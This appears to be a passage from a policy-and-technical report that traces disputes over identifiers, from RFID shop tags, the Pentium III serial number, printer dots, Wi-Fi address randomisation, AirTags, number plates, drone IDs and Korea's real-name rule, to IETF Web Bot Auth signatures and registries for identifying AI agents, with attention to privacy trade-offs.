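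California's legislators considered and rejected RFID privacy bills in 2004 and 2005, according to Juels. The binding laws that did pass banned forced RFID implants, a threat that had little to do with shopping. Frith counts at least four states with such bans: California, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Wisconsin.

Campaigners had more influence on passports. In 2004, 39 groups signed an open letter against RFID chips in passports. Governments introduced the chips anyway, but Juels attributes some changes in the technical requirements partly to lobbying by privacy advocates. By 2005 the US State Department planned to put metallic material in passport covers so that nobody could scan a closed passport from a distance. It was also considering encryption that a reading device could unlock only by optically scanning the passport.

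The European Commission made the most detailed proposal for shops in a recommendation of May 2009. It asked organisations to assess how an RFID system would affect privacy and to give the assessment to the authorities at least six weeks before deploying the system. It also asked shops to remove or deactivate tags at the till unless the customer chose to keep them working. If the assessment found no likely threat to privacy, a shop could leave the tags active but should offer a free and easy way to disable them. Industry groups then wrote a standard procedure for the assessments, and Europe's data protection authorities endorsed the procedure in 2011. The recommendation was not binding, so a shop faced no penalty under it for skipping the assessment. Shops that linked tags to identifiable people still had to follow European data protection law.

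### What consumers thought

Most Americans had no view of RFID at the height of the protests. An October 2003 survey of more than 1,000 US consumers, described by FTC staff, found that 77% had never heard of it. Nearly half of those who had heard of it had no opinion. About two-thirds named data sharing, targeted marketing or tracking through their purchases as a top concern. Among the benefits, 70% ranked the recovery of stolen goods and safer food and medicines highly. The staff's wording suggests that the figures on concerns cover only people who already knew about RFID, in which case they come from about 230 people.

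A later survey of more than 8,000 people found that fewer than 30% knew of RFID and that nearly two-thirds of all respondents worried about privacy abuses. People who had not heard of RFID were more likely to worry than those who had. Learning about the tags may reassure people, or people who follow new technology may already be less anxious about it.

The industry's private research was less encouraging. According to Out-Law's *Wal-Mart accused of unethical RFID trial*, 78% of consumers in a Procter & Gamble study reacted negatively on privacy grounds, and industry reassurances did not persuade them. Campaigners made this figure public, so it deserves less weight than the published surveys, but it suggests that more people shared CASPIAN's concerns than the 40 who demonstrated in Rheinberg.

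### Why did protest fade as tags spread?

Frith observes that public attention to RFID was greatest when few tags were in use. The prominent protests were in the mid-2000s and Google searches peaked around 2007, when shops were only beginning to use tags.

The pattern holds for goods in shops but not for RFID as a whole. Garfinkel and colleagues report that by November 2003 Philips alone had shipped more than a billion RFID devices, and that Roberti estimated 20 to 50 million Americans carried one, usually in a car key or a door pass. These devices drew far less protest than the tags in shops. People had chosen to carry most of them and could see what they were for, whereas a tag in a jumper mainly helped the shop.

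Cost is the best explanation for the lull that followed the protests. In 2004 a tag cost 20 to 40 cents, and speakers at the FTC workshop did not expect the target price of 5 cents before 2008. Software made up nearly three-quarters of the cost of a system, so cheaper tags alone would not have been enough. Shops had reason to wait because of these costs and because metal and liquids interfered with the radio signals, and while they waited, campaigners had little to protest against.

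Cost cannot explain the lack of large protests after tagging resumed. On 1 August 2010, Wal-Mart began tagging men's jeans, underwear and socks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had signed the 2003 statement, warned in *Wal-Mart Begins Tagging and Tracking Merchandise with RFID* (2010) that the tags could still be read at short range after customers left the shop. CASPIAN had feared something close to this in 2003, but nothing on the scale of the earlier boycotts followed.

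Frith suggests that companies might have adopted better privacy practices because they feared protests, which would explain why retail has had no major RFID scandal in the past ten years. The record supports part of this. The trials that caused the most anger involved cameras or hidden chips, while Levi's and Wal-Mart later used removable labels. But the lack of scandals is weak evidence that nobody misuses the tags, because a tag does not alert its owner when someone reads it.

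Frith also suggests that RFID came to seem minor beside the profiles that companies build from phones, browsing and card payments. If so, people found larger things to worry about, though they were no less exposed to tracking. Habituation, which the Auto-ID Center had counted on, is harder to distinguish from this. The survey in which people who knew of RFID worried less is consistent with habituation but does not prove it. The most plausible account is that high costs postponed mass tagging until the campaign had lost momentum, and that by then shops were doing less to anger people, who had greater reason to be angry about phones.

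This order of events matters for AI agents because the RFID campaigners had the most influence while companies were still running trials. Once an identifier is in wide use, public silence about it is poor evidence that people accept it.

### Item tagging in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers shipped 52.8 billion chips for long-range RFID tags in 2024, about six for every person alive, according to Saetia, Dobkin and Durgin (2025), in *Radio Frequency Identification*. Uniqlo, Victoria's Secret and Lululemon tag most of what they sell. Shops that used to count their stock by hand once or twice a year can now count it every week or month with the tags. Uniqlo also uses them for automated checkouts, a benefit customers can see.

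RFID tags have still not replaced the barcode, which shops scan about 10 billion times a day. The Auto-ID Center had imagined millions of networked readers in floors, lorries and shelves, with a single system for looking up any object. Saetia and colleagues instead describe a mix of barcodes, QR codes, short-range chips, long-range tags and Bluetooth beacons, each suited to different jobs.

Two developments could revive the old dispute. One is the EU's digital product passport, a record of a product's materials, repair and recycling that people open by scanning a code or chip on the product. A 2024 regulation lets the European Commission require passports for one product group after another and decide whether each passport covers a model, a batch or a single item. It forbids storing customers' personal data in the passport without their explicit consent. A separate regulation set February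 2027 as the starting date for electric vehicle battery passports. Saetia and colleagues expect RFID to carry some of these passports, although a QR code can do the same job and, unlike an RFID tag, can't be read through clothing.

Ordinary phones are also gaining long-range tag readers, which would end the shortage of readers that limited secret tracking in 2005. Saetia and colleagues expect such phones to become common within a couple of years. They add that the phones will need a short-range mode, so that people read the item in front of them and not one on a shelf several metres away.

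## What do other identifier disputes show?

Customers could remove most RFID tags from the things they bought, and shops used the tags mainly to count stock. Other disputes have concerned identifiers that people could not remove, or whose main purpose was to catch wrongdoers. In some, designers let the identifier change over time, and in one, a law required everyone who commented online to verify their name.

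### A serial number in every Pentium III

In January 1999 Intel disclosed that its next processor, the Pentium III, would carry a serial number that software could read. The company promoted it as a way to make online shopping safer and help businesses track their computers. According to an Intel technical note for programmers (1999), the number had 96 bits, as many as an EPC. The first 32 gave the processor's type and model, and the other 64 distinguished one chip from another.

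The Pentium III serial number could link identities that people had kept separate. Gladman's *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (1999) pointed out that if someone wrote under two pseudonyms from the same computer, a website that obtained the serial number both times could tell that both came from one machine. A letter to Intel's chief executive, quoted in the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), warned that the number could end anonymity on the web whether its default setting was on or off.

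Intel first offered a program that would let users switch the number off. After privacy groups complained, it said users would have to switch the number on instead. CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reported that the boycott continued because campaigners said PC makers, not Intel, controlled the setting. Intel's notes for the program (1999) partly support their claim: the number stayed on until someone installed the program, and the vast majority of computers left the factory with it on.

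Even with Intel's program installed, other software could get around the switch. Gladman explained that the number was readable from when the computer started until Windows ran the program. Any other installed software could ask Windows to run one of its components in that interval and read the number first. A setting in the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer, would have been harder to get around, but Intel recommended that the BIOS leave the number readable, and few owners knew how to change the setting.

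The number was also poor evidence of who was at the other end of a connection. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, argued that a website never examined the chip and received whatever number the visitor's software sent, so a fraudster could send a false number while honest users sent their real ones. Schneier saw one good use for the number, a list of stolen processors that buyers could check, but Intel had said it would not keep one. Intel told programmers in a note not to assume that the number was unique, because a chip running outside its specifications might report it wrongly.

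Two more groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt shipments, Tech Monitor reported. In May 2000 Intel confirmed that its next processor would not have the feature. The company denied that pressure from privacy groups was the reason, though a spokesman conceded "an element of negativity", according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000). Microsoft told The Register that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. The protest therefore succeeded against a feature that hardly anyone needed, so it is a weak precedent for identifiers that businesses depend on. Schneier's objection applies more directly to agents. If an agent merely sends its own number, an impostor can send any number, while the honest agent's number still links its user's visits.

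### Dots on the printed page

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of yellow dots to every page. Each dot is less than a millimetre across and hard to see without a magnifying glass or a blue light. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) decoded the pattern used by one line of Xerox printers, and its *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains how to read it. Their pattern is a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, repeated across the page. One row and one column are used to detect reading errors. The remaining 14 columns, of 7 bits each, hold the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number, with two digits to a column.

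*Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history drawn from government documents, traces the scheme to the early 1990s, when central banks expected colour copiers to let anyone counterfeit money and manufacturers worried about regulation. The manufacturers' trade association in Japan proposed a "voluntary arrangement", which seems to have started in 1993. Police scanned a suspect banknote, and software on a floppy disk identified the printer's manufacturer, which then identified the individual machine at no charge. By 1998 some 23 countries were receiving the software, and nobody had told the people who bought the printers about the scheme.

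When EFF's researchers decoded printers' tracking dots in 2005, the US Secret Service acknowledged a deal with manufacturers and said it used the information only to investigate counterfeiting. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* pointed out that no law limited the agency to that use. The use did spread in Europe, where by 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. Those documents may have been forged identity papers rather than political leaflets, but the central banks had not justified the system as a way to trace either. EFF reported that Franco Frattini, a European commissioner, found no specific law against the dots but said they might violate the right to privacy.

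The best-known case involving the dots is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at a US intelligence agency, leaked a classified report to a news outlet, and many accounts hold that the dots on the printout gave her away. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) repeats this as something reported. The FBI's sworn account, Garrick's *Criminal Complaint* (2017), does not mention the dots. It says that the outlet showed the agency a copy, and that creases suggested someone had printed the report and carried it out. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it, and only one of them had exchanged emails with the outlet from a work computer. Investigators may also have looked at the dots, but they had enough to single her out without them. An organisation that logs what happens on its own systems may not need to mark what leaves them.

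Researchers at TU Dresden examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and released a tool that scrambles the dots. A careful leaker or forger can use the tool, but most people who print a leaflet have never heard of the code. Since 2015 EFF has advised people to assume that all modern colour laser printers mark their pages in some way, and in 2017 it added that the marks need not be yellow dots. The Pentium number lasted little more than a year under public criticism. Because the dots were secret, hardly anyone could object to them for about twelve years, and by then they were in offices everywhere. The secrecy also meant that no legislature had set out who could use the code or for what, and AI watermarks raise the same question.

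### Phones that change their numbers

Every Wi-Fi device has a 48-bit number called a MAC address. The first half identifies the manufacturer and the second half the device. A phone looking for a network repeatedly broadcasts short messages called probe requests, and for years each one carried the phone's permanent address. Anyone with a cheap receiver could follow a phone from place to place, much as an RFID reader could follow a tagged coat, but over longer distances and without powering the device being tracked.

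Apple made the first large-scale attempt to stop this in September 2014, when iPhones began to use random, changing addresses in their probe requests. Other manufacturers followed slowly and often badly. Martin, Mayberry and colleagues recorded about 66 million probe requests over two years and found that they could defeat the protection on about 96% of Android phones (*A Study of MAC Address Randomization in Mobile Devices*, 2017). Most of these phones did not randomise at all, and some of the others occasionally sent their real address by mistake.

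Other phones could be identified by a second number they sent. Some included an identifier computed from the permanent address, so an attacker could calculate the identifiers for all likely addresses in advance and look up the match. Phones also numbered their requests in sequence. If address A sent request 1,000 and address B sent request 1,001 a moment later, both addresses almost certainly belonged to the same phone. Martin and colleagues found one attack that worked on every device they tested. An attacker who already knew a phone's permanent address could send a control message to it, and the phone would answer even while using a random address for everything else.

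Four years later, protection had improved. In *Three Years Later*, Fenske, Brown and colleagues (2021) tested 160 phone models made between 2012 and 2020 in a box that blocked outside signals, with a small robot tapping the screen to imitate use. Seven years after Apple's change, very new phones with current software generally protected their owners well, but many older models still in wide use did not.

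Mobile operating systems now randomise a device's MAC address by default, according to *State of Affairs for Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses* (Zúñiga, Bernardos and Andersdotter, 2025), an overview for the IETF. Trials at standards meetings in 2014 and 2015 showed that two devices almost never picked the same random address, but that other numbers could still identify a device, such as the one it sends when it asks a network for an internet address. All of these numbers have to change at the same moment. If a phone replaces its MAC address at noon and its internet address five minutes later, an observer can use the overlap to link the old identity to the new one. Researchers also keep trying to group random addresses by the technical details sent with them. *MAC Address De-Randomization Using Multi-Channel Sniffers and Two-Stage Clustering* (2024) does this with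 recordings of 22 known devices in isolation, which is much easier than doing it in a railway station.

Some network operators recognise returning customers by their MAC address, which fails when the address changes. An engineering group has been working since 2020 on ways to restore such services without restoring the tracking. One existing compromise is for the phone to generate a separate address for each network and keep it. A café can then recognise a returning phone, but two cafés can't use the addresses to match their records. An agent could similarly keep a separate, lasting pseudonym for each website.

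Apple and Google also gave each phone a fixed advertising identifier that every app could read, so companies could combine what a person did in a fitness app with what they did in a game. Users could reset or limit it if they found the setting. In April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking someone across other companies' apps, and an app without permission now receives only zeros instead of the identifier. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change in *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022). The rule did keep the identifier from apps that lacked consent. But the apps contained about as much tracking software as before, and nine of them obtained a shared substitute, a fingerprint that a company's server computed from details of the device.

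### The tracker's owner and the tracker's target

The person who carries a Wi-Fi device is also the person who needs protection, but with Apple's AirTag, a coin-sized tracker that went on sale in April 2021, they can be different people. An owner attaches the tag to a bunch of keys, for example, and it broadcasts a changing code over Bluetooth, a short-range radio system. Any passing iPhone that picks up the code encrypts its own location so that only the owner can decrypt it, then sends it to Apple. The owner's phone has the sequence of codes, so it can request the matching reports. A stranger who records the broadcasts sees only codes that look unrelated and cannot follow the owner.

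If someone hides a tracking tag in a former partner's car, changing the tag's identifier every 15 minutes protects the stalker, because the victim's phone can't recognize that the same tag has followed it from home to work to a friend's house. A permanent identifier would expose the hidden tag, but it would also let anyone follow the millions of people who use tags only to find their keys.

Apple and Google published a joint proposal in May 2023, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers*, and the IETF then set up a working group on the subject. The proposal makes the rate of change depend on where the owner is:

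1. While the tag is near its owner's phone, it changes its Bluetooth address every 15 minutes.
2. Once the two have been apart for more than about 30 minutes, the tag marks its broadcasts as "separated" and keeps the same address for 24 hours.
3. Other people's phones watch for a separated tag that moves with them, and warn them if they find one.
4. The person who receives the warning can make the tag play a sound. A tag that has been separated for some time, chosen at random between 8 and 24 hours, also makes a sound by itself when it moves.
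5. Whoever finds the tag can read its serial number and a fragment of the owner's phone number or email address, which may be enough to recognise someone they know. The police can ask the manufacturer for the rest with a valid legal request.

Everyone gives up some protection. Strangers can track a lost bag for up to a day at a time, compared with 15 minutes for a bag beside its owner. A stalking victim gets no warning until their phone has detected the tag enough times. If the stalker lives with the victim, the warning may never come, because the tag keeps returning to its owner. Warnings also took years to reach everyone. AirTags could alert iPhone users from the start, but Android users at first had only the tag's sound, which began after three days. Google began adding automatic AirTag alerts to Android phones in July 2023. In May 2024, Apple and Google launched alerts under their shared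 specification, which also covers other makers' trackers.

The rules work only for tags that comply with them. In 2022 Fabian Bräunlein, a security researcher, built a homemade tag that used Apple's network and switched among 2,000 codes. It tracked a volunteer with an iPhone for more than five days without setting off a warning. The compromise therefore addresses stalkers who use shop-bought trackers, probably the majority, but not those skilled enough to build their own.

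Agents create the same conflict when they act on people who did not choose to deal with them. If an agent sends someone a hundred threatening messages under a hundred pseudonyms, the pseudonyms protect the agent's user but also keep the recipient from seeing that the messages share a source. The tracker rules suggest that an agent could show different identifiers to strangers who have no reason to compare them, but keep the same identifier for each person it contacts.

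### Public plates and restricted registers

Anyone on the street can read a number plate, but only some people may look up the vehicle keeper's name. Number plates existed before that restriction did. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator had obtained her address from California's motor vehicle records. The US Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 then limited who could receive such records and for what purposes. A witness to a hit-and-run can still give the plate number to the police, but a man who takes an interest in a driver should not be able to use it to find out where she lives.

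This balance relied on nobody writing down many plates. Now an automatic reader on a bridge or a patrol car photographs each passing vehicle, converts the plate to text and stores it with the time and place. Few of the records concern a suspect. The ACLU found in *You Are Being Tracked* (2013) that for every million plates police read in Maryland, 47 had a possible connection to a stolen car, a wanted person or another serious matter. If the police keep the other records, they have a travel history of people they had no reason to watch. The limit on looking up names gives little protection against this, because anyone who knows the neighbourhood can identify the driver of a car that spends every night in one street and every day outside one office.

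Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that police must delete their record of a license plate at once if the plate matches nothing on their list. It went further in December 2018, holding that even a check that finds no match interferes with the driver's rights and needs a sufficient reason. Many American police forces keep their plate records for months or years.

Most drones in the United States must broadcast an identifier by radio, which works like a number plate. The rule dates from 2021, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has enforced it since March 2024. Every second, the drone must send its identifier, its position and the position of the person flying it. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the message, but only the FAA and the police and security agencies with which it shares the information can connect the identifier to a name.

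Supporters of making drones broadcast an identifier and the pilot's position argue that there is no other clue to who is responsible for a drone over an airport or a prison, and that police cannot stop it without finding the pilot. Pilots object mainly to broadcasting their position, because it tells an angry neighbour or a thief where to find them at that moment, which a number plate does not. The FAA's first proposal would also have required most drones to report over the internet to a commercial service, which could have created a central record of flights. After tens of thousands of public comments, the FAA dropped the internet requirement and kept the local broadcast. It also allowed for an identifier that changes with each flight in place of the serial number.

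Tyler Brennan, who ran a shop for drone hobbyists, challenged the rule as warrantless surveillance. A federal appeals court rejected his challenge in 2022, reasoning that people who fly drones in the open generally cannot expect their location during the flight to be private. The court left room for later cases about what the government does with stored data, and the history of number plates suggests that those cases would be the important ones. Limiting who can look up names restricts individual queries but has little effect on someone who collects every sighting.

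### Real names behind online comments

In July 2007, South Korea tried to make people behave better online by requiring large websites to verify users before letting them post. Sites usually did this by checking a user's name against their resident registration number, a permanent number that every citizen has. In 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site could identify them, and the authorities or an injured party could ask for their name.

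The measured benefit was small. According to a widely quoted figure from the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, malicious comments fell by 0.9 percentage points in the first year. In *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (2011), Daegon Cho found a clearer improvement. Frequent posters became less abusive, and participation dropped only temporarily. The two results are compatible if the rule restrained some habitual offenders without changing the general tone. Neither comes from an experiment, so other changes in those years may have contributed.

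The risk became clear in July 2011, when hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people, from SK Communications, which ran the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld. Korean companies also collected registration numbers for other reasons, so the rule was not the only cause, but it required every large site to handle information it did not need for displaying comments.

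In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It found no evidence that unlawful posts had declined significantly, and noted that users could move to foreign sites that the rule did not reach. In 2009, for example, Google had turned off comments and uploads for YouTube accounts set to Korea, but users could still post by choosing another country. The court weighed the rule's doubtful benefit against the discouragement of lawful speech and the risk of leaks. It reasoned that the state had treated everyone who wanted to comment as a potential offender, when it could pursue actual offenders through network addresses and court orders. The court did not hold that anonymity must always prevail.

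### The identifiers compared

A restricted register protected people best where the public identifier was also short-lived or hard to collect. Where the identifier was permanent and machines could collect it easily, as with number plates, observers could learn a great deal without the register. In Korea the public saw only nicknames, and the danger came from the number of companies that held people's real names.

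| Identifier | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Who can reach the name behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III serial number | Any software on the computer, and websites through it | Life of the chip | Any company that links the number to a customer |
| Printer dots | Anyone with a magnifier and the code | Serial number: life of the printer; dots: life of the page | Police, through the manufacturer and its sales records |
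| Original Wi-Fi address | Any receiver in range | Life of the device | Any network or shop that links it to a customer |
| Randomised Wi-Fi address | Any receiver in range | From minutes to as long as the phone remembers a network | A network that the user signs in to |
| Advertising identifier | Apps; on iPhones since 2021, only with consent | Until the user resets it | Apps that know the user, and companies that buy their data |
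| AirTag | Any Bluetooth receiver in range | 15 minutes near the owner, 24 hours when separated | Police, through Apple; a finder sees part of a phone number |
| Number plate | Anyone who can see the car, and cameras | Usually years | Police and others whom the law permits |
| Drone Remote ID | Any suitable receiver in range | Life of the drone, or one flight | The FAA, and agencies it shares data with |
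| Korean comment nickname, 2007–2012 | Any reader of the site | As long as the account | The site, the authorities, and anyone who broke into its database |

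## How does an agent prove who runs it?

Schneier objected to the Pentium III serial number because a website had to accept whatever number the visitor's software sent. A website has the same problem when a program identifies itself as a well-known travel assistant. The IETF is working on a scheme called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests with its deployer's secret key. The website can then check which internet domain's key signed a request without learning who the user is.

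### Why names, addresses and shared keys fail

Every browser sends websites a short description of itself, called the User-Agent string. Any program can copy another's string. Meunier and Major (2026) describe another problem in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the main Web Bot Auth draft. An agent that drives the Chromium browser may need the string to identify it as Chromium so that pages display properly, but also to let sites distinguish it from other Chromium users.

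Many deployers publish a list of the IP addresses that their agents use. An address is harder to fake than a name, but the deployer often rents it from a cloud company. The cloud company lists the address as its own, and little ties the deployer's list to whoever is using the address today. A deployer can buy a block of addresses instead, but this is slow and expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. A site can also look up the domain name registered for an address, but minutes from the IETF (2025) list operational problems with that method.

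A deployer could instead agree on a secret key with each website. That works for a few partners, but not for an agent that may visit any site on the web. If many sites hold the same secret, any of them can leak it or use it to impersonate the agent. A shared secret is also poor evidence in a dispute, because the website knows it too and could have written the request itself.

### How Web Bot Auth works

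Web Bot Auth avoids shared secrets by using signatures, so each site needs only the deployer's public key. Suppose that the travel assistant's deployer controls the domain assistant.example:

1. The deployer publishes its public key in a file at a fixed location on its domain.
2. When the assistant asks the airline for a page of fares, it signs selected parts of the request and adds the address of its domain.
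3. The airline fetches the key file over an encrypted connection, which confirms that assistant.example really served it. The airline keeps a copy for later requests.
4. The airline checks the signature and its expiry time, then decides how to treat the request.

The assistant's request might contain the following:

| Part of the request | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Request line | GET /fares/lisbon | Asks for the page of fares |
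| Host | airline.example | Names the site |
| Signature-Agent | assistant.example, written as a full secure web address | Tells the airline where to find the public key |
| Signature-Input: signed parts | @method, @authority, @path, signature-agent | Lists what the signature covers: the word GET, the airline's domain, the page and the assistant's domain |
| Signature-Input: created and expires | 1788782400 and 1788782700 | Makes the signature valid from 12:00 to 12:05 UTC on 7 September 2026 |
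| Signature-Input: keyid | A string of 43 characters | Picks out one public key in the file by its fingerprint |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | States what the signature is for |
| Signature | A long string of characters | The value that the airline checks |

The assistant could have signed less, because the draft requires a signature to cover only the site's domain and the Signature-Agent entry, not the page or the type of request. Anyone who sees such a minimal signature can reuse it for any page or action on the airline's site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which is still long enough for a thief to make many bookings.

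When an assistant buys a ticket, the passenger's name and the fare are usually in the body of the request. The signature does not cover the body unless the assistant adds a digest (a short fingerprint of the body) and signs that too. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and computing one would slow down agents that send large files. An airline that wants evidence of what the assistant ordered therefore has to require one.

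The airline must also look up each key together with its domain. Suppose the airline stores keys by fingerprint alone, and an impostor sends it a properly signed request from impostor.example. The impostor can then sign a second request with the same key but give assistant.example as its address. The airline finds the stored fingerprint, confirms the signature and credits the request to the wrong company. The real deployer cannot detect this, because the airline never fetches the deployer's key file. Web Bot Auth therefore forbids lookups by key alone.

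### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a secret key signed the covered parts of the request, and that the domain publishes the matching public key. It also lets the airline recognise the same domain next time. The request might still be a copy that someone else resent before the signature expired.

A valid signature does not show that an agent's operator is honest. A fraudster can register a domain that looks like the travel company's, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If the airline blocks that domain, the fraudster can register another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest programs that want sites to recognise them. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing an agent's identity is not enough for a site to decide whether to let it in.

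The signature also doesn't show that the user approved the booking. A request can carry a second signature, for example from a remote browser that the assistant uses, but the second signature shows only that the browser forwarded the request. Web Bot Auth leaves chains of delegation to other specifications.

The airline also does not learn the user's identity, or even the deployer's legal name. To claim a refund or sue, it needs something else that connects the domain assistant.example to a business, such as a contract or a registration record. This matters less for everyday decisions, because an airline can limit traffic from a domain without knowing who owns it.

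### Keys that should not point to a person

In early August 2026, Meunier and Major wrote that a signing key "MUST NOT be tied to a specific human individual". The capitals mark an absolute prohibition in IETF documents. A key was to represent a role, a company or an automated service, so that nobody could use it to track or profile a person.

The revision of 18 August removed the ban on personal keys. The current text explains that a personal key exposes its holder and that a company's key avoids this. A deployer that gave every user a separate key would have broken the earlier rule but would comply with the current text.

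Meunier and Major kept a weaker rule, that software should avoid long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless they are strictly necessary. They also recommend that deployers be able to replace their keys. Both measures protect users less than they seem to, because sites record the domain's address as the identifier. Meunier and Major chose the address so that a deployer can change keys and keep its reputation. Recording the address is harmless if thousands of people share the travel assistant's domain. But if someone runs an agent on a personal domain, two sites could match their records by the address even if the keys changed every day. One of the draft's examples has this weakness, because a user called Alice has an agent that signs as agent.alice.example.

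Another recommendation could undermine the privacy rules. Meunier and Major advise giving each automated client its own key pair to make attribution possible. If "client" means the travel assistant as a product, all its users share a key. But if a deployer takes it to mean each running instance, the key's fingerprint becomes a serial number that every site can read, much like the one in the Pentium III.

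### When is a crowd large enough to hide in?

When all of the assistant's users share one key and one domain, the airline learns that somebody who uses the assistant wants to fly to Lisbon. The more users there are, the better this hides each one. About 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world. Learning that someone is one of 10 million users provides 9.7 bits, while learning that they are one of 20 provides 28.6.

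Other details then reduce the number of possible matches. Suppose a hotel site has obtained a passenger's travel plans from the airline and wants to find that passenger's visit. That week, 10,000 of the assistant's users visited the site. If 1 in 50 of them wanted the same arrival date, about 200 other visitors match. If 1 in 40 of those wanted Lisbon, 5 remain. If 1 in 100 of those asked for a step-free room, the expected number of others is 0.05, so a visit that matches all three details is almost certainly the passenger's.

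If only 20 of the deployer's users visited the hotel site, an average of 0.38 others would share the user's arrival date, and there would be a 68% chance that none did. Both calculations assume that the details are independent of one another. A user is hidden only among the deployer's users who visited the same site in the same period, and that group can be tiny even for a product with millions of customers. If a firm runs an agent for five employees, each is hidden among at most four others on any site, and a person who runs an agent alone is not hidden at all. Even a large group stops hiding the user once they log in or the site recognises a cookie from an earlier visit.

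A crowd also hides people who misuse an agent. If one user of the assistant keeps reserving seats without paying, an airline that sees only the shared identifier has to block every user or put up with the abuse. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a general problem in which services see only intermediaries, not the individuals behind them. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), Cloudflare counted 14 problems that agents cause, nearly all of which burden websites. Rijo also reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one account behind a shared agent.

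A hash is a string calculated from other data in a way that is hard to reverse. The privacy of any such ID depends on what goes into the calculation. If the deployer combines the account number with a secret and the name of the site, each site receives a different string. The airline can then block one person, but it cannot match its records with the hotel's. If the deployer hashes only an email address, every site receives the same string, so sites can match their records and the deployer no longer blends in with other users. A site with a list of email addresses could also hash them and look for a match, much as researchers did with phones that computed a second identifier from their permanent Wi-Fi address.

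### What the working group left out

The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group covers search crawlers, web archivers and AI agents that retrieve or interact with content for people. It excludes authenticating the person behind an agent, "tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots", and interfaces meant only for programs. The group's standards would therefore apply when the assistant reads the airline's ordinary website, but not when it calls a booking system directly or deals with another company's agent.

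Websites may still use reputation to decide how to treat bots, even though the group may not standardise it. Once the airline can reliably recognise assistant.example, it can keep a score for that domain and share it with others. At a meeting in Montréal in November 2025, Martin Thomson described the whole problem as one of reputation and of offering some bots better service, according to IETF minutes (2025). Mark Nottingham, who presented the original case for the work, acknowledged that reputations built up over time could concentrate traffic in a few bots.

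Several engineers at that meeting opposed the approach. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy traffic without ending anonymous browsing. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can show it different prices or block it. Gillmor also feared that signatures would mainly create a fast lane for well-resourced companies. Alissa Cooper doubted that a bot's identity was a good guide to its behaviour. Thibault Meunier, who co-wrote the draft, replied that the aim was to give bots fair access to the web.

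Signing is voluntary, so the price-checking bot could send no signature. Meunier and Major state that a site can learn nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, and that a missing signature is no reason to treat the request differently. Gillmor's objection becomes serious if sites start to demand signatures, as some advisers already recommend. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, proposes "No signature, no entry" for consequential requests from agents. That is a reasonable condition for changing someone's bank details, but applying it to looking at prices would shut out the independent tester along with the abusers.

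In July 2026, Rescorla and Barnes proposed an alternative in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. Their system lets a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit traffic rates without tying a request to a particular sender.

The working group nevertheless adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, as the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows. Adoption means the group will develop the text, but it does not make the text a standard. The charter had set April 2026 as the date for sending finished specifications to the IETF's steering group for approval, so the work was already months behind. The adopted version expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

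### Registries and permanent records

A domain name reveals little about what an agent does. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a *signature agent card*, a public file in which a deployer describes its agent. The card can give the agent's name, contact addresses, purpose, expected number of requests and the location of its keys. It can also state whether a user triggers the requests or the program crawls on its own. A registry lists the addresses of these cards, and anyone can run one, either publicly or for authorised readers only.

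A card for a personal agent could contain its owner's email address and a description of what the owner looks for, while a card for a travel company's product contains nothing about individual users. In the June 2026 draft, the privacy section contains only the word "TODO" and some advice on access logs. Most of a card's contents are also the deployer's own claims. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious registrants may list properties that are not theirs, and they require readers to verify any signatures.

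The Agent Name Service (ANS), a Linux Foundation project, gives an agent a name based on a domain and a version number. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives the example of version 1.0.0 of an agent at payments.example.com. ANS links the name to a certificate, which is a signed statement that a key belongs to that name, and to a record in a transparency log. Another agent can then check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current and that the other party holds the key. Applications still have to decide what that party may do. The ANS specifications, like those for agent cards, are drafts.

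A transparency log is a public list designed so that its operator can add entries but cannot quietly change or delete old ones. A company can protect itself against false registrations in its name by watching the log for entries it did not request. The drawback is that entries remain after an agent is shut down. If someone registers an agent under a domain containing their surname, the log will continue to show the name and the date.

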